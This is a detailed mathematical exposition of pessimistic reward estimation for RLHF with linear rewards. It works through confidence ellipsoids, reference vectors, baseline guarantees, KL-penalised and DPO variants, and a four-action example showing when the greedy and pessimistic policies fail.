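In the earlier dataset of 100 comparisons, 90 varied only accuracy and 10 only verbosity, so Σ_D has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Let λ = 0, f = 0.3 and θ̂ = (1.25, −1.25), and suppose a policy's average features are 0.4 above v in accuracy and 0.4 below it in verbosity. The estimated reward is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The square root is √(0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1) = 1.33, so the penalty is 0.3 × 1.33 = 0.4 and the lower bound is 0.6. The worst parameter, which attains this bound, is (1.15, −0.35). Its accuracy weight is only 0.1 lower than in θ̂, but its verbosity weight is 0.9 higher.

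Whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*, the lower bounds of all policies are valid at once, however many policies the rule considers.

Jiang and Xie describe the same kind of bound for general offline reinforcement learning. They keep every value function that fits the data well enough, a set known as the version space, and take the lowest value that any function in the set assigns to the policy. With a general function class, finding that minimum requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each policy. With a linear model, a single matrix inverse, computed once and used for every policy, replaces these optimisations.

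### An equality that should be an inequality

Zhu and colleagues state that the closed form equals the minimum over their confidence set, but this holds only if θ_low satisfies two restrictions that the derivation above ignores. The set contains only parameters in Θ_B, so their entries must sum to zero and their length must be at most B.

In the example, the entries of the minimizing parameter do not sum to zero, since 1.15 − 0.35 = 0.8. The parameters in the ellipsoid whose entries do sum to zero have the form (t, −t) with t at least 0.95, so the true minimum is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, while the formula gives 0.6. The formula never overestimates the minimum, because dropping the zero-sum restriction enlarges the set. Its value is therefore still a valid lower bound, and the performance guarantee still holds.

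A developer can recover the loss from the sum-to-zero restriction exactly. To do so, they subtract the average of each feature vector's entries from every entry in that vector, which changes no reward when θ sums to zero. Recomputing Σ_D from these centered vectors and inverting M only over directions that sum to zero gives 0.76.

With the length restriction, the minimum has no equally simple formula, but no parameter of length at most B can give x_π a reward below −B‖x_π‖. The closed form can fall well below this floor. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the corrected radius was 7.1. If x_π has length 1 both in the ordinary sense and under M⁻¹, the penalty is also 7.1, but with B = 2 the rewards that any two allowed parameters give x_π differ by at most 4. Finding the exact minimum within both the ellipsoid and the length bound is a small convex problem that standard solvers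 handle.

### What the reference vector does

Comparisons carry information about differences between responses, while φ(s,a) describes a single response. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one prompt and two responses, a with features (1, 1) and b with features (1, 0). Every recorded difference is (0, 1) or (0, −1), so Σ_D has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. Without a reference vector, the length of a's features under M⁻¹ is

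√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)).

This is 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ goes to 0. The penalty does too, because f does not shrink to zero for a fixed number of comparisons. The cause is the first feature, which no comparison can test because both responses share it. Setting v = φ(s,b) removes this feature from x. Then a has x = (0, 1), whose length is 1/√(1 + λ) and never exceeds 1, and b has x = (0, 0) and no penalty.

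Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector v does not change the resulting policy. This holds for the greedy policy, because every estimate shifts by the same amount, θ̂·v. But subtracting v can change the pessimistic policy, because it changes the penalties by different amounts.

| Reference vector | Lower bound of a | Lower bound of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −6.53 | −7.00 | a |
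| features of b | −0.20 | 0 | b |
| features of a | 0 | −1.20 | a |

The estimated advantage of a is 0.5, with an uncertainty of about 0.7 either way, so the data don't show which response is better. With a reference vector, the rule chooses the response that supplied it. Without one, both responses have a penalty of about 7, but the penalties differ by only 0.03, so the policy is practically greedy and chooses a. The difference between the penalties goes to zero as λ falls.

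So v acts as the default when the evidence is inconclusive. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, so that more responses are close to it in well-covered directions. Feature vectors from a language model rarely repeat exactly, so their average is more practical. A bad choice of v can make the pessimistic rule fail where a good choice succeeds, as the four-action example below shows.

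### Doing no worse than a baseline

A developer usually already has a policy, such as the model before RLHF. If we call that policy π_ref and set v to its average feature vector, then x_π is zero for π_ref. Its estimated reward, penalty, and lower bound are therefore all zero, regardless of the data.

The chosen policy π̂ has the highest lower bound of all the candidates. If the baseline is one of them, LCB(π̂) is at least 0. With probability at least 1 − δ the ellipsoid contains θ*, and then

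(expected reward of π̂) − (expected reward of π_ref) = θ*·x_π̂ ≥ LCB(π̂) ≥ 0.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on average. This guarantee holds even if the data don't cover good responses. With only ten comparisons, the rule will probably return the baseline. When LCB(π̂) is positive, it also gives the developer a lower bound on the improvement before deployment.

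The guarantee depends on having a large enough f, so a positive lower bound computed with the misprinted curvature constant would guarantee nothing.

### Penalising the average or each response

The penalty so far depends on the policy's average features. The more common form in offline reinforcement learning, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, subtracts a penalty from the estimate for each state and action separately. For linear rewards this gives each response the score

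θ̂·(φ(s,a) − v) − f·√((φ(s,a) − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(s,a) − v)),

and the policy picks the highest score for each prompt.

The penalty on the average can be much smaller than the average of the per-response penalties. Suppose there is one feature, M = 1, and two equally likely prompts. A policy's response has φ − v = +1 on one prompt and −1 on the other. The average is x_π = 0, so the penalty on the average is zero. Each response has a penalty of f, so the average of the per-response penalties is f.

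Here the average penalty gives the right answer. The policy's total reward is θ − θ = 0 for every θ, so it has no uncertainty. The per-response score is computed with θ̂ − f on one prompt and θ̂ + f on the other, but the true parameter cannot have both values. In general, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms (Jensen's inequality), so with the same ellipsoid the average penalty is never larger than the per-response one.

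*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar argument for problems with many steps. It applies pessimism only to a policy's value at the initial state, because excess pessimism is harder to prevent when a method penalises every state and action.

Averaging feature vectors also reduces the penalty when the vectors don't cancel. Suppose 100 equally likely prompts each involve a different weight, and the data cover all the weights equally well. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of the same length is a tenth as long as each vector, so the average penalty is a tenth of the per-response penalty. The penalty shrinks because no parameter in the ellipsoid has the maximum error in all 100 directions at once.

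The comparison changes if the two penalties come from different confidence sets. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) discusses the case where each prompt-response pair has its own weight and the data contain scores. Its LCB rule uses the bandit penalty, which for a response with N scores is proportional to √(log(SA/δ)/N), where S and A are the numbers of prompts and responses. Together, the separate intervals form a box instead of an ellipsoid. The box contains a parameter with the maximum error in every coordinate at once, so averaging does not reduce the penalty. But the sides of the box grow only with √log(SA), whereas the radius of the ellipsoid grows with √d, and here d = SA. Separate intervals can therefore be competitive when responses share no features, but the ellipsoid is the natural choice when they share a few hundred features across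 millions of prompts.

### Cancelling uncertainty across prompts

The average penalty can lead to surprising choices. The earlier dataset, with 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal of Σ_D, provides an example when f = 0.3 and θ̂ = (0.6, 0.1). There are two equally likely prompts. The baseline gives one response to each, and v is the average feature vector of these responses. The alternative response to prompt 1 is one unit more accurate and one unit more verbose than the baseline's. The alternative response to prompt 2 is equally accurate and one unit less verbose.

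| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | x_π | Estimated reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alternative | baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| baseline | alternative | (0, −0.5) | −0.05 | 0.47 | −0.52 |
| alternative | alternative | (0.5, 0) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The rule picks both alternatives. The one on prompt 2 is estimated to be 0.1 worse than the baseline's response, but choosing it cancels the dependence on the poorly known verbosity weight. The gain in accuracy remains, and the policy beats the baseline by at least 0.14 for every parameter in the ellipsoid.

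If we measure each response against the baseline's response to the same prompt, the alternatives score 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 and −0.1 − 0.95 = −1.05. Both scores are negative, so the per-response rule keeps the baseline on both prompts and gains nothing.

The average penalty is better if the developer cares only about the average over prompts, which is all the suboptimality formula includes. But it probably gives the person who sent prompt 2 a worse response in order to secure a statistical guarantee about that average. This seems hard to justify if prompt 2 is a medical question.

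The per-response penalty can give a guarantee for each prompt, provided that v varies with the prompt. If v(s) is the feature vector of the baseline's response to s, that response scores zero, so the chosen response scores at least zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is therefore no worse than the baseline on every prompt simultaneously. A single v for all prompts would lose this guarantee, because the features of the baseline's response to any one prompt differ from the baseline's average features. It would also penalise features that describe only the prompt, such as its topic. Those features are identical for both responses in a comparison, so comparisons provide no information about them, and they inflate the penalties just as the shared feature did in the two-response example.

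A language model samples its responses, so v(s) has to be an average over them. Individual samples differ from v(s) and have their own penalties. To keep the guarantee, the developer must add "sample from the baseline" as an option with a score of zero.

### What the search costs

The per-response rule treats each prompt separately, so it also works on prompts that arrive later. For example, a developer can sample n responses to a new prompt, score them, and keep the highest-scoring one. The developer inverts M once and stores the inverse. Scoring a response then takes about d² multiplications, compared with d for the estimated reward alone. With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, which is small next to the billions of multiplications a large language model performs to produce a single token.

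Under the average penalty, the best response to one prompt depends on the responses to the others, as the table above showed. With |S| prompts and |A| responses to each, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, or 10^100 for 100 prompts with ten responses each.

No known algorithm finds the policy with the highest lower bound efficiently in every case. Suppose there is only one feature, its estimated weight θ̂ is 0, and each prompt s has two possible responses, with φ − v equal to +c_s and −c_s. Finding a policy with no penalty then means dividing the numbers c_s into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

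Allowing randomised policies makes the problem much easier. Let π(a|s) be the probability of giving response a to prompt s. The average features are linear in these probabilities and the penalty is convex in them, so LCB(π) is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global one. The lower bound and the baseline guarantee still hold.

Randomising can also raise the lower bound. With the same Σ_D, f and θ̂ as in the table, suppose a single prompt has two responses whose features minus v are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their lower bounds are −0.3 and −0.5, so a deterministic rule would choose a baseline with a lower bound of zero. Choosing each response with probability 1/2 gives x_π = (1, 0), an estimate of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.32, so the lower bound is 0.28.

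The concave problem has |S| × |A| unknowns, but an equivalent problem has only d. For randomised policies, the minimax theorem lets us exchange the order of the two optimisations, so the highest lower bound equals

min over θ in the ellipsoid of [average over s of max_a θ·φ(s,a) − θ·v].

For a fixed θ, the inner maximum is found by choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt separately. The function in brackets is convex in θ, and each evaluation takes one pass through the prompts and responses. At the solution θ̃, the pessimistic policy gives only responses that maximise θ̃·φ(s,a), so it is greedy for one cautiously chosen parameter, except at prompts where several responses tie. The probabilities at the ties still matter because they produce the cancellation. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, some optimal policy randomises on at most d prompts, where d is the number of features. If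 there are far more prompts than features, making the policy deterministic on those prompts lowers the bound only slightly.

A language model still has too many possible responses to list, so both rules need a sample of candidates or a reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the exact maximum.

### Policies over several steps

The closed form also applies to comparisons of whole trajectories when the developer knows how actions change the state. Zhu and colleagues replace the average features of a response with the expected total features along the policy's trajectory. The reward is still linear in that vector, so the formula for the lower bound does not change.

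This method fails if labellers judge a single action by its long-run value. Then θ̂·φ(s,a) estimates Q*(s,a), the total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, so the ellipsoid gives a lower bound on Q*. Pessimism needs a lower bound on the policy's own value, which these labels do not provide because the policy may not act optimally afterwards. For example, an action can win comparisons because it leads to a state with one excellent continuation, and a policy that misses this continuation can earn less than the lower bound on Q*. Zhu and colleagues note that the greedy policy still works when the data cover all directions well, and they describe constructing a valid lower bound for the other cases as an open problem.

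### Adding a KL penalty

In practice, RLHF does not simply maximise reward. Developers also penalise the policy for moving away from the model they started with, π_0. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, combine this with pessimistic MLE. Their objective is

J(π) = average over s of [ average reward r* under π − η·KL(π‖π_0) ],

where η > 0 is a chosen constant. KL(π‖π_0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/π_0(a|s)) when π picks the responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π_0 rarely gives.

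Their penalty looks different from the one above but is the same. They define Σ_off as λI plus the sum of x_i x_iᵀ, where Zhu and colleagues use the average. The factor of n then moves out of the radius, which becomes

β = C·√( (d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB² ).

Dividing their λ by n turns β times the length under Σ_off⁻¹ into f times the length under M⁻¹. They also repeat the misprint in γ, writing B instead of 2B in the exponents. For B = 2, this gives 1/γ = 9.5 when it should be 57.

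The algorithm has two options. Option I uses the average penalty and maximises

θ̂·x_π − β·‖x_π‖_(Σ_off⁻¹) − η·(average KL(π‖π_0)).

Option II uses the per-response penalty. It first computes a pessimistic reward for every response,

r̂(s,a) = θ̂·φ(s,a) − β·‖φ(s,a) − v‖_(Σ_off⁻¹),

and then maximises the average of r̂ minus the KL penalty. The solution is the Gibbs policy

π̂(a|s) = π_0(a|s)·exp(r̂(s,a)/η) / Z(s),

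where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute r̂ = η log(π̂/π_0) + η log Z into the objective. For any policy π it becomes η log Z(s) − η·KL(π‖π̂), which is largest when π = π̂.

Suppose π_0 gives response a 90% of the time and response b 10% of the time, and η = 0.1. The estimated rewards are 0.6 for a and 0.8 for b. Without pessimism, the odds of b to a are (0.1/0.9) × e² = 0.82, so the policy gives b 45% of the time. If the penalties are 0.1 for a and 0.5 for b, the pessimistic rewards are 0.5 and 0.3. The odds fall to (0.1/0.9) × e^(−2) = 0.015, and the policy gives b 1.5% of the time.

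Xiong and colleagues define their policy class as the Gibbs policies of linear rewards. Option II's r̂ is not linear because it contains a vector norm, so its policy generally lies outside that class. The proof still holds because it uses only the Gibbs formula and the fact that π̂ can give every response that π_0 can.

For Option I they offer no closed form, but the minimax argument supplies most of one. If we search over all randomised policies, the solution is the Gibbs policy of a linear reward θ̃·φ(s,a), where θ̃ lies in the ellipsoid and minimises

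average over s of η log Σ_a π_0(a|s)·exp(θ·φ(s,a)/η) − θ·v.

This is a smooth convex problem in d unknowns, but θ̃ depends on all the prompts together, and each step requires averaging over responses. Option II is easier to use with existing software because a developer can give r̂ to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, as if it were an ordinary reward.

### The bounds for the two options

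Xiong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Option I satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β·‖x_π‖_(Σ_off⁻¹)

for any comparison policy π in the class. The bound for Option II is

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β·(average of ‖φ(s,a) − v‖_(Σ_off⁻¹) under π) − η·(average KL(π‖π̂)).

The proof for Option II first divides the difference into three parts: the average of r* − r̂ under π, the average of r̂ − r* under π̂, and −η·KL(π‖π̂). Xiong and colleagues motivate the penalty by saying that it puts r̂ below r* for every response, which is true only after adding a constant, because the data cannot determine the level of the reward. This constant, (θ̂ − θ*)·v, appears in the first two parts with opposite signs and cancels. The rest of the part under π̂ is at most zero because the penalty is at least as large as the error. The part under π contains an error and a penalty, each at most β times the length,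 which gives the factor of 2.

Xiong and colleagues call the bound for Option I sharper because it averages inside the norm. As printed, however, only the bound for Option II includes a negative KL term, so it can be the smaller of the two. This difference comes from the proof. If Option I searches over all randomised policies, its objective is concave enough for the same term to appear in its bound. Later work uses this curvature to obtain faster rates.

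Option I also keeps the baseline guarantee. Set v to the average features of π_0. The comparison policy π_0 then has x_π = 0, so J(π̂) is at least J(π_0). Since π_0 has no KL penalty, this means that

(expected reward of π̂) − (expected reward of π_0) ≥ η·(average KL(π̂‖π_0)).

The true expected reward must therefore rise by at least η times the policy's KL divergence from π_0. With η = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 2 has a true expected reward at least 0.2 higher than that of π_0. With another baseline, the guarantee covers only the combined objective J, so the reward could fall if the KL penalty fell by more. Option II has no such guarantee with a single v, because individual responses from π_0 still have penalties.

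Option II can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons directly, by treating η log(π(a|s)/π_0(a|s)) as the reward of response a. Xiong and colleagues invert the Gibbs formula with the penalty included. Writing b(s,a) for the penalty, the loss for a pair with winner w and loser l becomes

−log sigmoid( η log(π(w|s)/π_0(w|s)) − η log(π(l|s)/π_0(l|s)) + b(s,w) − b(s,l) ).

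The published loss omits the minus sign, but the proof maximises the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to the version here. Z(s) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. With fixed features, the penalties depend only on which pairs people compared, so a developer can compute them before training.

The extra terms act as a margin. Suppose the comparisons imply a reward gap of 1 between the winner and the loser, and η = 0.1. Ordinary DPO raises the log-odds of the winner over the loser by 1/0.1 = 10 relative to π_0. If the winner's penalty is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.1, the margin accounts for 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the gap, and the log-odds rise by only 0.3/0.1 = 3.

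## A worked example with four actions

Zhu and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and four possible responses to prove that the greedy policy can fail. Because there is only one prompt, a policy is a choice of one action. Their Theorem 3.9 states that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's is at most C·log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ.

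The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so the first feature lowers the reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1. The third feature is zero for all four actions and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. The longest feature vector has length √2, and B is 2.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
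| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of actions 1 and 2, one comparison of actions 2 and 3, and none involving action 4, which is the best action. But action 4 differs from action 3 in exactly the way that action 1 differs from action 2, by one unit of the second feature. Each comparison of actions 1 and 2 therefore also helps to estimate how much better action 4 is than action 3.

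The actions thus form two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The data determine the differences within each group well, but only one label provides evidence about which group is better.

### How one label misleads the greedy policy

Action 2 has a reward 1 lower than action 3, so it wins their only comparison with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269. Suppose it does. Raising θ₁ then always makes the recorded label more probable, so the fit raises it until the length limit stops it. If action 1 has won its expected 52.5% of the common comparisons, θ̂₂ is 0.10. The largest θ₁ that keeps the length at 2 is then 1.36, and the estimate is

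θ̂ = (1.36, 0.10, −1.46).

The estimated rewards of the four actions are 1.46, 1.36, 0 and 0.10. The greedy policy picks action 1, whose true reward is −0.9, and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. If θ̂₂ had been negative by chance, the policy would have picked action 2 and lost 1.1.

In the other 73% of datasets, action 3 wins and θ₁ goes to the opposite limit. This gives θ̂ = (−1.46, 0.10, 1.36), and the greedy policy correctly picks action 4. As n grows, its expected loss approaches 0.269 × 1.0, or about 0.27.

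The published proof gives a smaller number, 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13. The factor of 0.5 comes from Zhu and colleagues' result that, for n above 500, action 2 wins at least 45% of the common comparisons with probability at least 0.5. They need some such condition because the length limit makes the weights depend on one another. If action 1 won nearly every common comparison, the fit would push θ₂ toward the largest value the limit allows, where θ₁ is negative, and the greedy policy would avoid actions 1 and 2 by luck.

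So the theorem covers every n above 1, but its proof covers only n above 500. A direct calculation closes the gap. The greedy policy picks action 1 or 2 exactly when θ̂₁ is positive. If action 2 has beaten action 3, the derivative of the loss at θ₁ = 0 shows that θ̂₁ can be negative only when

(wins of action 1 over action 2) > 0.804(n − 1) + 1.

This is impossible with six or fewer comparisons in total. It is most likely at n = 7, where action 1 must win all six common comparisons, which happens 2% of the time. The greedy policy therefore loses at least 1 with probability at least 0.269 × 0.98 = 0.26 at every n above 1, which is well over the theorem's figure of 0.1.

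### Why more comparisons do not help

The rare pair gets one comparison whether n is 10 or 10 million. All the additional labels compare actions 1 and 2, so they improve θ̂₂ but provide no information about θ₁.

Although the theorem refers to "a sampling distribution", the distribution in the construction changes with n, because the rare pair's share of the data is 1/n. So the greedy policy's failure here is not a failure of consistency in the usual sense, where the sampling distribution stays fixed as the data grow. If the share were fixed at 1%, the pair would have about 10 comparisons at n = 1,000 and 100 at n = 10,000, and the greedy policy would soon be nearly always right. Action 2 wins the majority about 5% of the time with 11 comparisons and less than 0.1% of the time with 51.

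The example shows that no total number of comparisons is enough to make the greedy policy safe, because however large n is, there is a dataset of n comparisons in which one label determines the outcome. This seems relevant to language models, where most pairs of responses appear at most once, although shared features usually link them to many other pairs.

The example also shows that the MLE can converge in the metric of Lemma 3.1 even though one of its weights never improves. After a wrong label, θ̂₁ is off by 2.36 at every n. Measured by Σ_D, that error has length 2.36/√n, which is 0.075 at n = 1,000 and goes to zero as n grows.

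### The pessimistic choice

The data covariance Σ_D is diagonal, with entries 1/n, (n − 1)/n and 0. The zero comes from the third feature, so Σ_D has no inverse. Setting λ = 0 is still safe because the third feature is zero for every action, so we can drop it and invert the remaining two-by-two matrix. Neither of the conditions that Zhu and colleagues give for setting λ = 0 strictly holds here, since θ* has a weight of 0.9 on the third feature, where Σ_D is zero.

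With v = 0, the penalties are

- action 1: f·√(n + n/(n − 1))
- action 2: f·√n
- action 3: 0
- action 4: f·√(n/(n − 1)).

(Zhu and colleagues print the last length, which is the coverage coefficient of the best action, as n/(n − 1) without the square root. Both are close to 1, so the slip is harmless.)

This example uses f = √(24/n), which is 0.155 at n = 1,000 and 0.049 at n = 10,000. This is the textbook large-sample radius for two weights at 95% confidence when every comparison is nearly even. Large-sample theory does not apply to a weight with only one comparison, but here the length limit bounds the error in θ̂₁. A normal approximation for θ̂₂ suggests that the ellipsoid contains θ* in about 98% of datasets.

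The table shows the bounds after the rare comparison has gone the wrong way.

| Action | Estimate | Penalty, n = 1,000 | Lower bound, n = 1,000 | Penalty, n = 10,000 | Lower bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 4.90 | −3.44 | 4.90 | −3.44 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 4.90 | −3.54 | 4.90 | −3.54 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.155 | −0.055 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

At n = 1,000 the rule picks action 3 and loses 0.1, but at n = 10,000 it picks action 4 and loses nothing. It switches at about 2,400 comparisons, when the penalty on action 4 falls below that action's estimated advantage of 0.10.

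The penalties on actions 1 and 2 stay at 4.90 because f shrinks like 1/√n while the length of their features grows like √n. Both facts reflect the single comparison behind θ̂₁. If that comparison had gone the right way, the lower bounds of actions 1 and 2 would have been about −6.3, and the pessimistic rule's choice would not have changed at either sample size, even though this one label decides the greedy policy's choice.

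The closed form gives actions 1 and 2 lower values than any allowed parameter would. If we also enforce the length limit, their lower bounds at n = 1,000 rise to about −1.4 and −1.5. Both are still well below zero, so the choice does not change.

(These figures are for deterministic policies. If we allow randomised ones, the highest lower bound at n = 10,000 belongs to a policy that gives action 1 about 0.3% of the time and action 4 otherwise. Its true loss is 0.003.)

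### The radius the theory requires

The radius f in Lemma 3.1 is much larger. With C = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.05 and the corrected curvature constant (1/γ = 288), f is about 22 at n = 1,000 and 7.1 at n = 10,000. The lower bound for action 4 is then about −22 at n = 1,000 and −7 at n = 10,000, and the rule picks action 3 at both sample sizes.

The pessimistic policy chooses action 4 only once f falls below 0.1, which takes about 50 million comparisons, or about 400 million with C = √8, the value that the proof supports. Until then, the policy loses 0.1. This is less than the greedy policy's average loss of 0.27, but a developer would need a very large number of comparisons to get the improvement that the theorem promises. The bound in Theorem 3.9 doesn't make this clear, because L and B are fixed in this problem and the "universal constant" C can absorb the factor of 288.

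The recorded feature differences both have length 1. Using them lowers 1/γ from 288 to 9.5 and, with C = 1, lowers the required number of comparisons from 50 million to about 54,000.

The λ that Zhu and colleagues suggest would make things worse. At n = 1,000 it is about 125, far larger than any entry of Σ_D, so the penalty is almost the same for one unit of the first feature (2.83) as for one unit of the second (2.82), even though the data contain one comparison for the first and 999 for the second. The rule still picks action 3, but only because that action has no penalty.

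### When the reference vector is in the wrong group

Action 3 has no penalty because its features equal v. Setting v = 0 therefore makes action 3 the default in this problem, even though this choice looks like using no reference vector. Action 3 happens to be in the better group.

Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector. Here that is action 2's, v = (1, 0, 0), because action 2 appears in all n comparisons. Actions 3 and 4 differ from v in the first feature, so the large penalty now falls on them. The next table uses the same radius as before and assumes, in the rule's favor, that the rare comparison went the right way, which gives θ̂ = (−1.46, 0.10, 1.36).

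| Action | Estimate relative to action 2 | Penalty, n = 1,000 | Lower bound, n = 1,000 | Penalty, n = 10,000 | Lower bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.155 | −0.055 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 4.90 | −3.44 | 4.90 | −3.44 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 4.90 | −3.34 | 4.90 | −3.34 |

The rule picks action 2 at n = 1,000 and loses 1.1. At n = 10,000 it picks action 1 and loses 1.0.

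Within Θ_B, the estimated advantage over action 2 is at most 1.63 for action 3 and 2.83 for action 4, while the penalty on each is at least 4.90 at every n. The pessimistic rule therefore selects only actions 1 and 2, whatever the labels. It always loses at least 1, whereas the greedy policy loses that much in only 27% of datasets. Enforcing the length limit exactly does not help, because the lower bounds of actions 3 and 4 remain near −1.4.

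The averages over all datasets, calculated with the same normal approximation, are:

| Rule | Average loss, n = 1,000 | Average loss, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pessimistic, v = features of action 3 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| Pessimistic, v = features of action 2 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Setting v to the average of all the recorded feature vectors fails in the same way. That average is close to (1, 0.5, 0), which is midway between the feature vectors of actions 1 and 2.

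These results are consistent with the theory. With v at action 2, the method is guaranteed only to do no worse than action 2, and that guarantee holds here. One label can't rule out that action 2 is better than action 3, so a rule that requires 95% confidence of doing no worse than action 2 can't choose an action outside action 2's group. The upper bound on the loss also stops shrinking, because action 4 is now about √n away from v in the bound's metric.

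But they do affect how we should read Theorem 3.9. If we keep v = 0 and the same comparisons but change the true parameter to (1, 0.1, −1.1), action 1 becomes the best, with a reward of 1.1. The pessimistic rule still picks action 3 or 4 whatever the labels, so its reward is now always at least 1 below the best. The greedy policy again picks the wrong group in only about 27% of datasets. The theorem's proof excludes this version by requiring that the data cover the best action well relative to v. In this example, pessimism does better than the greedy policy when v is in the same group as the best action and worse when v is in the other group. A developer can't tell which case applies from the comparisons alone.

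Spreading the comparisons more evenly would reduce this dependence on v. Suppose the developer had planned the dataset to include k comparisons between actions 2 and 3. The penalty for crossing between the groups would be about √(24/k), and if the estimates were close to the truth, roughly 22 such comparisons would be enough for the rule to pick action 4 instead of action 2. The rest of the 10,000 labels could still all go to comparisons between actions 1 and 2.

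### What the simulations add

Zhu and colleagues ran both rules on this construction, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As n grew, the MLE's error in the Σ_D metric shrank but the greedy policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero. A hundred repetitions are enough to show the difference, since the greedy policy's average loss of 0.27 would have a standard error of about 0.04.

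The fall in the pessimistic policy's loss is harder to explain. The description of the experiment gives neither f nor v. With v = 0 and the radius from Lemma 3.1, the rule would pick action 3 in every run up to n = 500, so its loss would stay at 0.1. Even with f = √(24/n), the average loss at n = 500 would be about 0.09. The simulated policy therefore probably used a much smaller radius than the theorem requires. A smaller radius may be sensible, but the simulation then tests a tuned version of the rule without the theorem's guarantee. The simulation also uses the same construction as the proof, so it doesn't measure how often real preference data have this structure.

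Pessimistic MLE did less well in a later simulation. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) compares it with the ordinary MLE and a new method on another bandit problem designed to be hard. The experiment fits the rewards by stochastic gradient descent, then lets the policy move further and further from its starting point. Both the MLE and pessimistic MLE overoptimised, while the new method reached the best reward. The paper suggests that pessimism may have failed because nothing in the experiment bounded the rewards.

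The four-action problem shows how that could happen. If we remove the length limit and action 2 again wins its only comparison, gradient descent keeps raising θ̂₁ for as long as it runs. The penalty on action 1 stays at 4.90, so its lower bound becomes positive once θ̂₁ passes 4.80, and with more training it exceeds the lower bounds of all the other actions. Pessimism worked in the tables above partly because B limited how much one label could distort the estimate.

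### Greedy choices with a KL penalty

Theorem 3.9 is about a policy that picks the highest estimate. For the objective with a KL penalty, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves strong guarantees for algorithms that use the estimates directly, without optimism or pessimism. The paper attributes this to the structure of the optimal policies for that objective. Such a policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model π_0 by at most e^(R/η), where R is the range of the rewards. So if the compared responses come from π_0, a response that this policy gives often can't be very rare in the data.

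The four-action dataset lacks that link, because the share of comparisons that involve action 3 goes to zero whatever π_0 is. Suppose π_0 chooses each action with probability 1/4 and η = 1. If the rare comparison is labelled wrongly, the policy fitted to the raw estimates chooses action 1 or 2 about 80% of the time. It falls 0.60 short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective, while π_0 falls 0.12 short. Averaged over both outcomes of the rare comparison, the shortfall of the fitted policy is about 0.17 for large n, so training on these data would on average be worse than keeping π_0. The KL penalty makes greedy estimates safe only if the comparisons cover the responses that π_0 gives.

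## What the suboptimality bound promises

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues limits how much expected reward the pessimistic policy π̂ can lose compared with the best policy π*. The limit depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the length of a policy's average features relative to v, measured by the inverse of M = Σ_D + λI:

cov(π) = √(x_πᵀ M⁻¹ x_π).

With probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2f·cov(π*),

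where f is the radius of the ellipsoid. The penalty on a policy is f·cov(π), so the loss is at most twice the penalty on the best policy.

### The proof

Let R(π) = θ*·x_π be a policy's true expected reward relative to v. Adding and subtracting the lower bounds of the two policies splits the loss into three differences:

R(π*) − R(π̂) = [R(π*) − LCB(π*)] + [LCB(π*) − LCB(π̂)] + [LCB(π̂) − R(π̂)].

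The middle difference cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest lower bound of all policies. The last one cannot be positive if the ellipsoid contains θ*, because every lower bound is then valid. Only the difference for π* remains. Substituting the closed form of the lower bound gives

R(π*) − LCB(π*) = (θ* − θ̂)·x_π* + f·cov(π*).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error term (θ* − θ̂)·x_π* is at most f·cov(π*), so the total is at most 2f·cov(π*).

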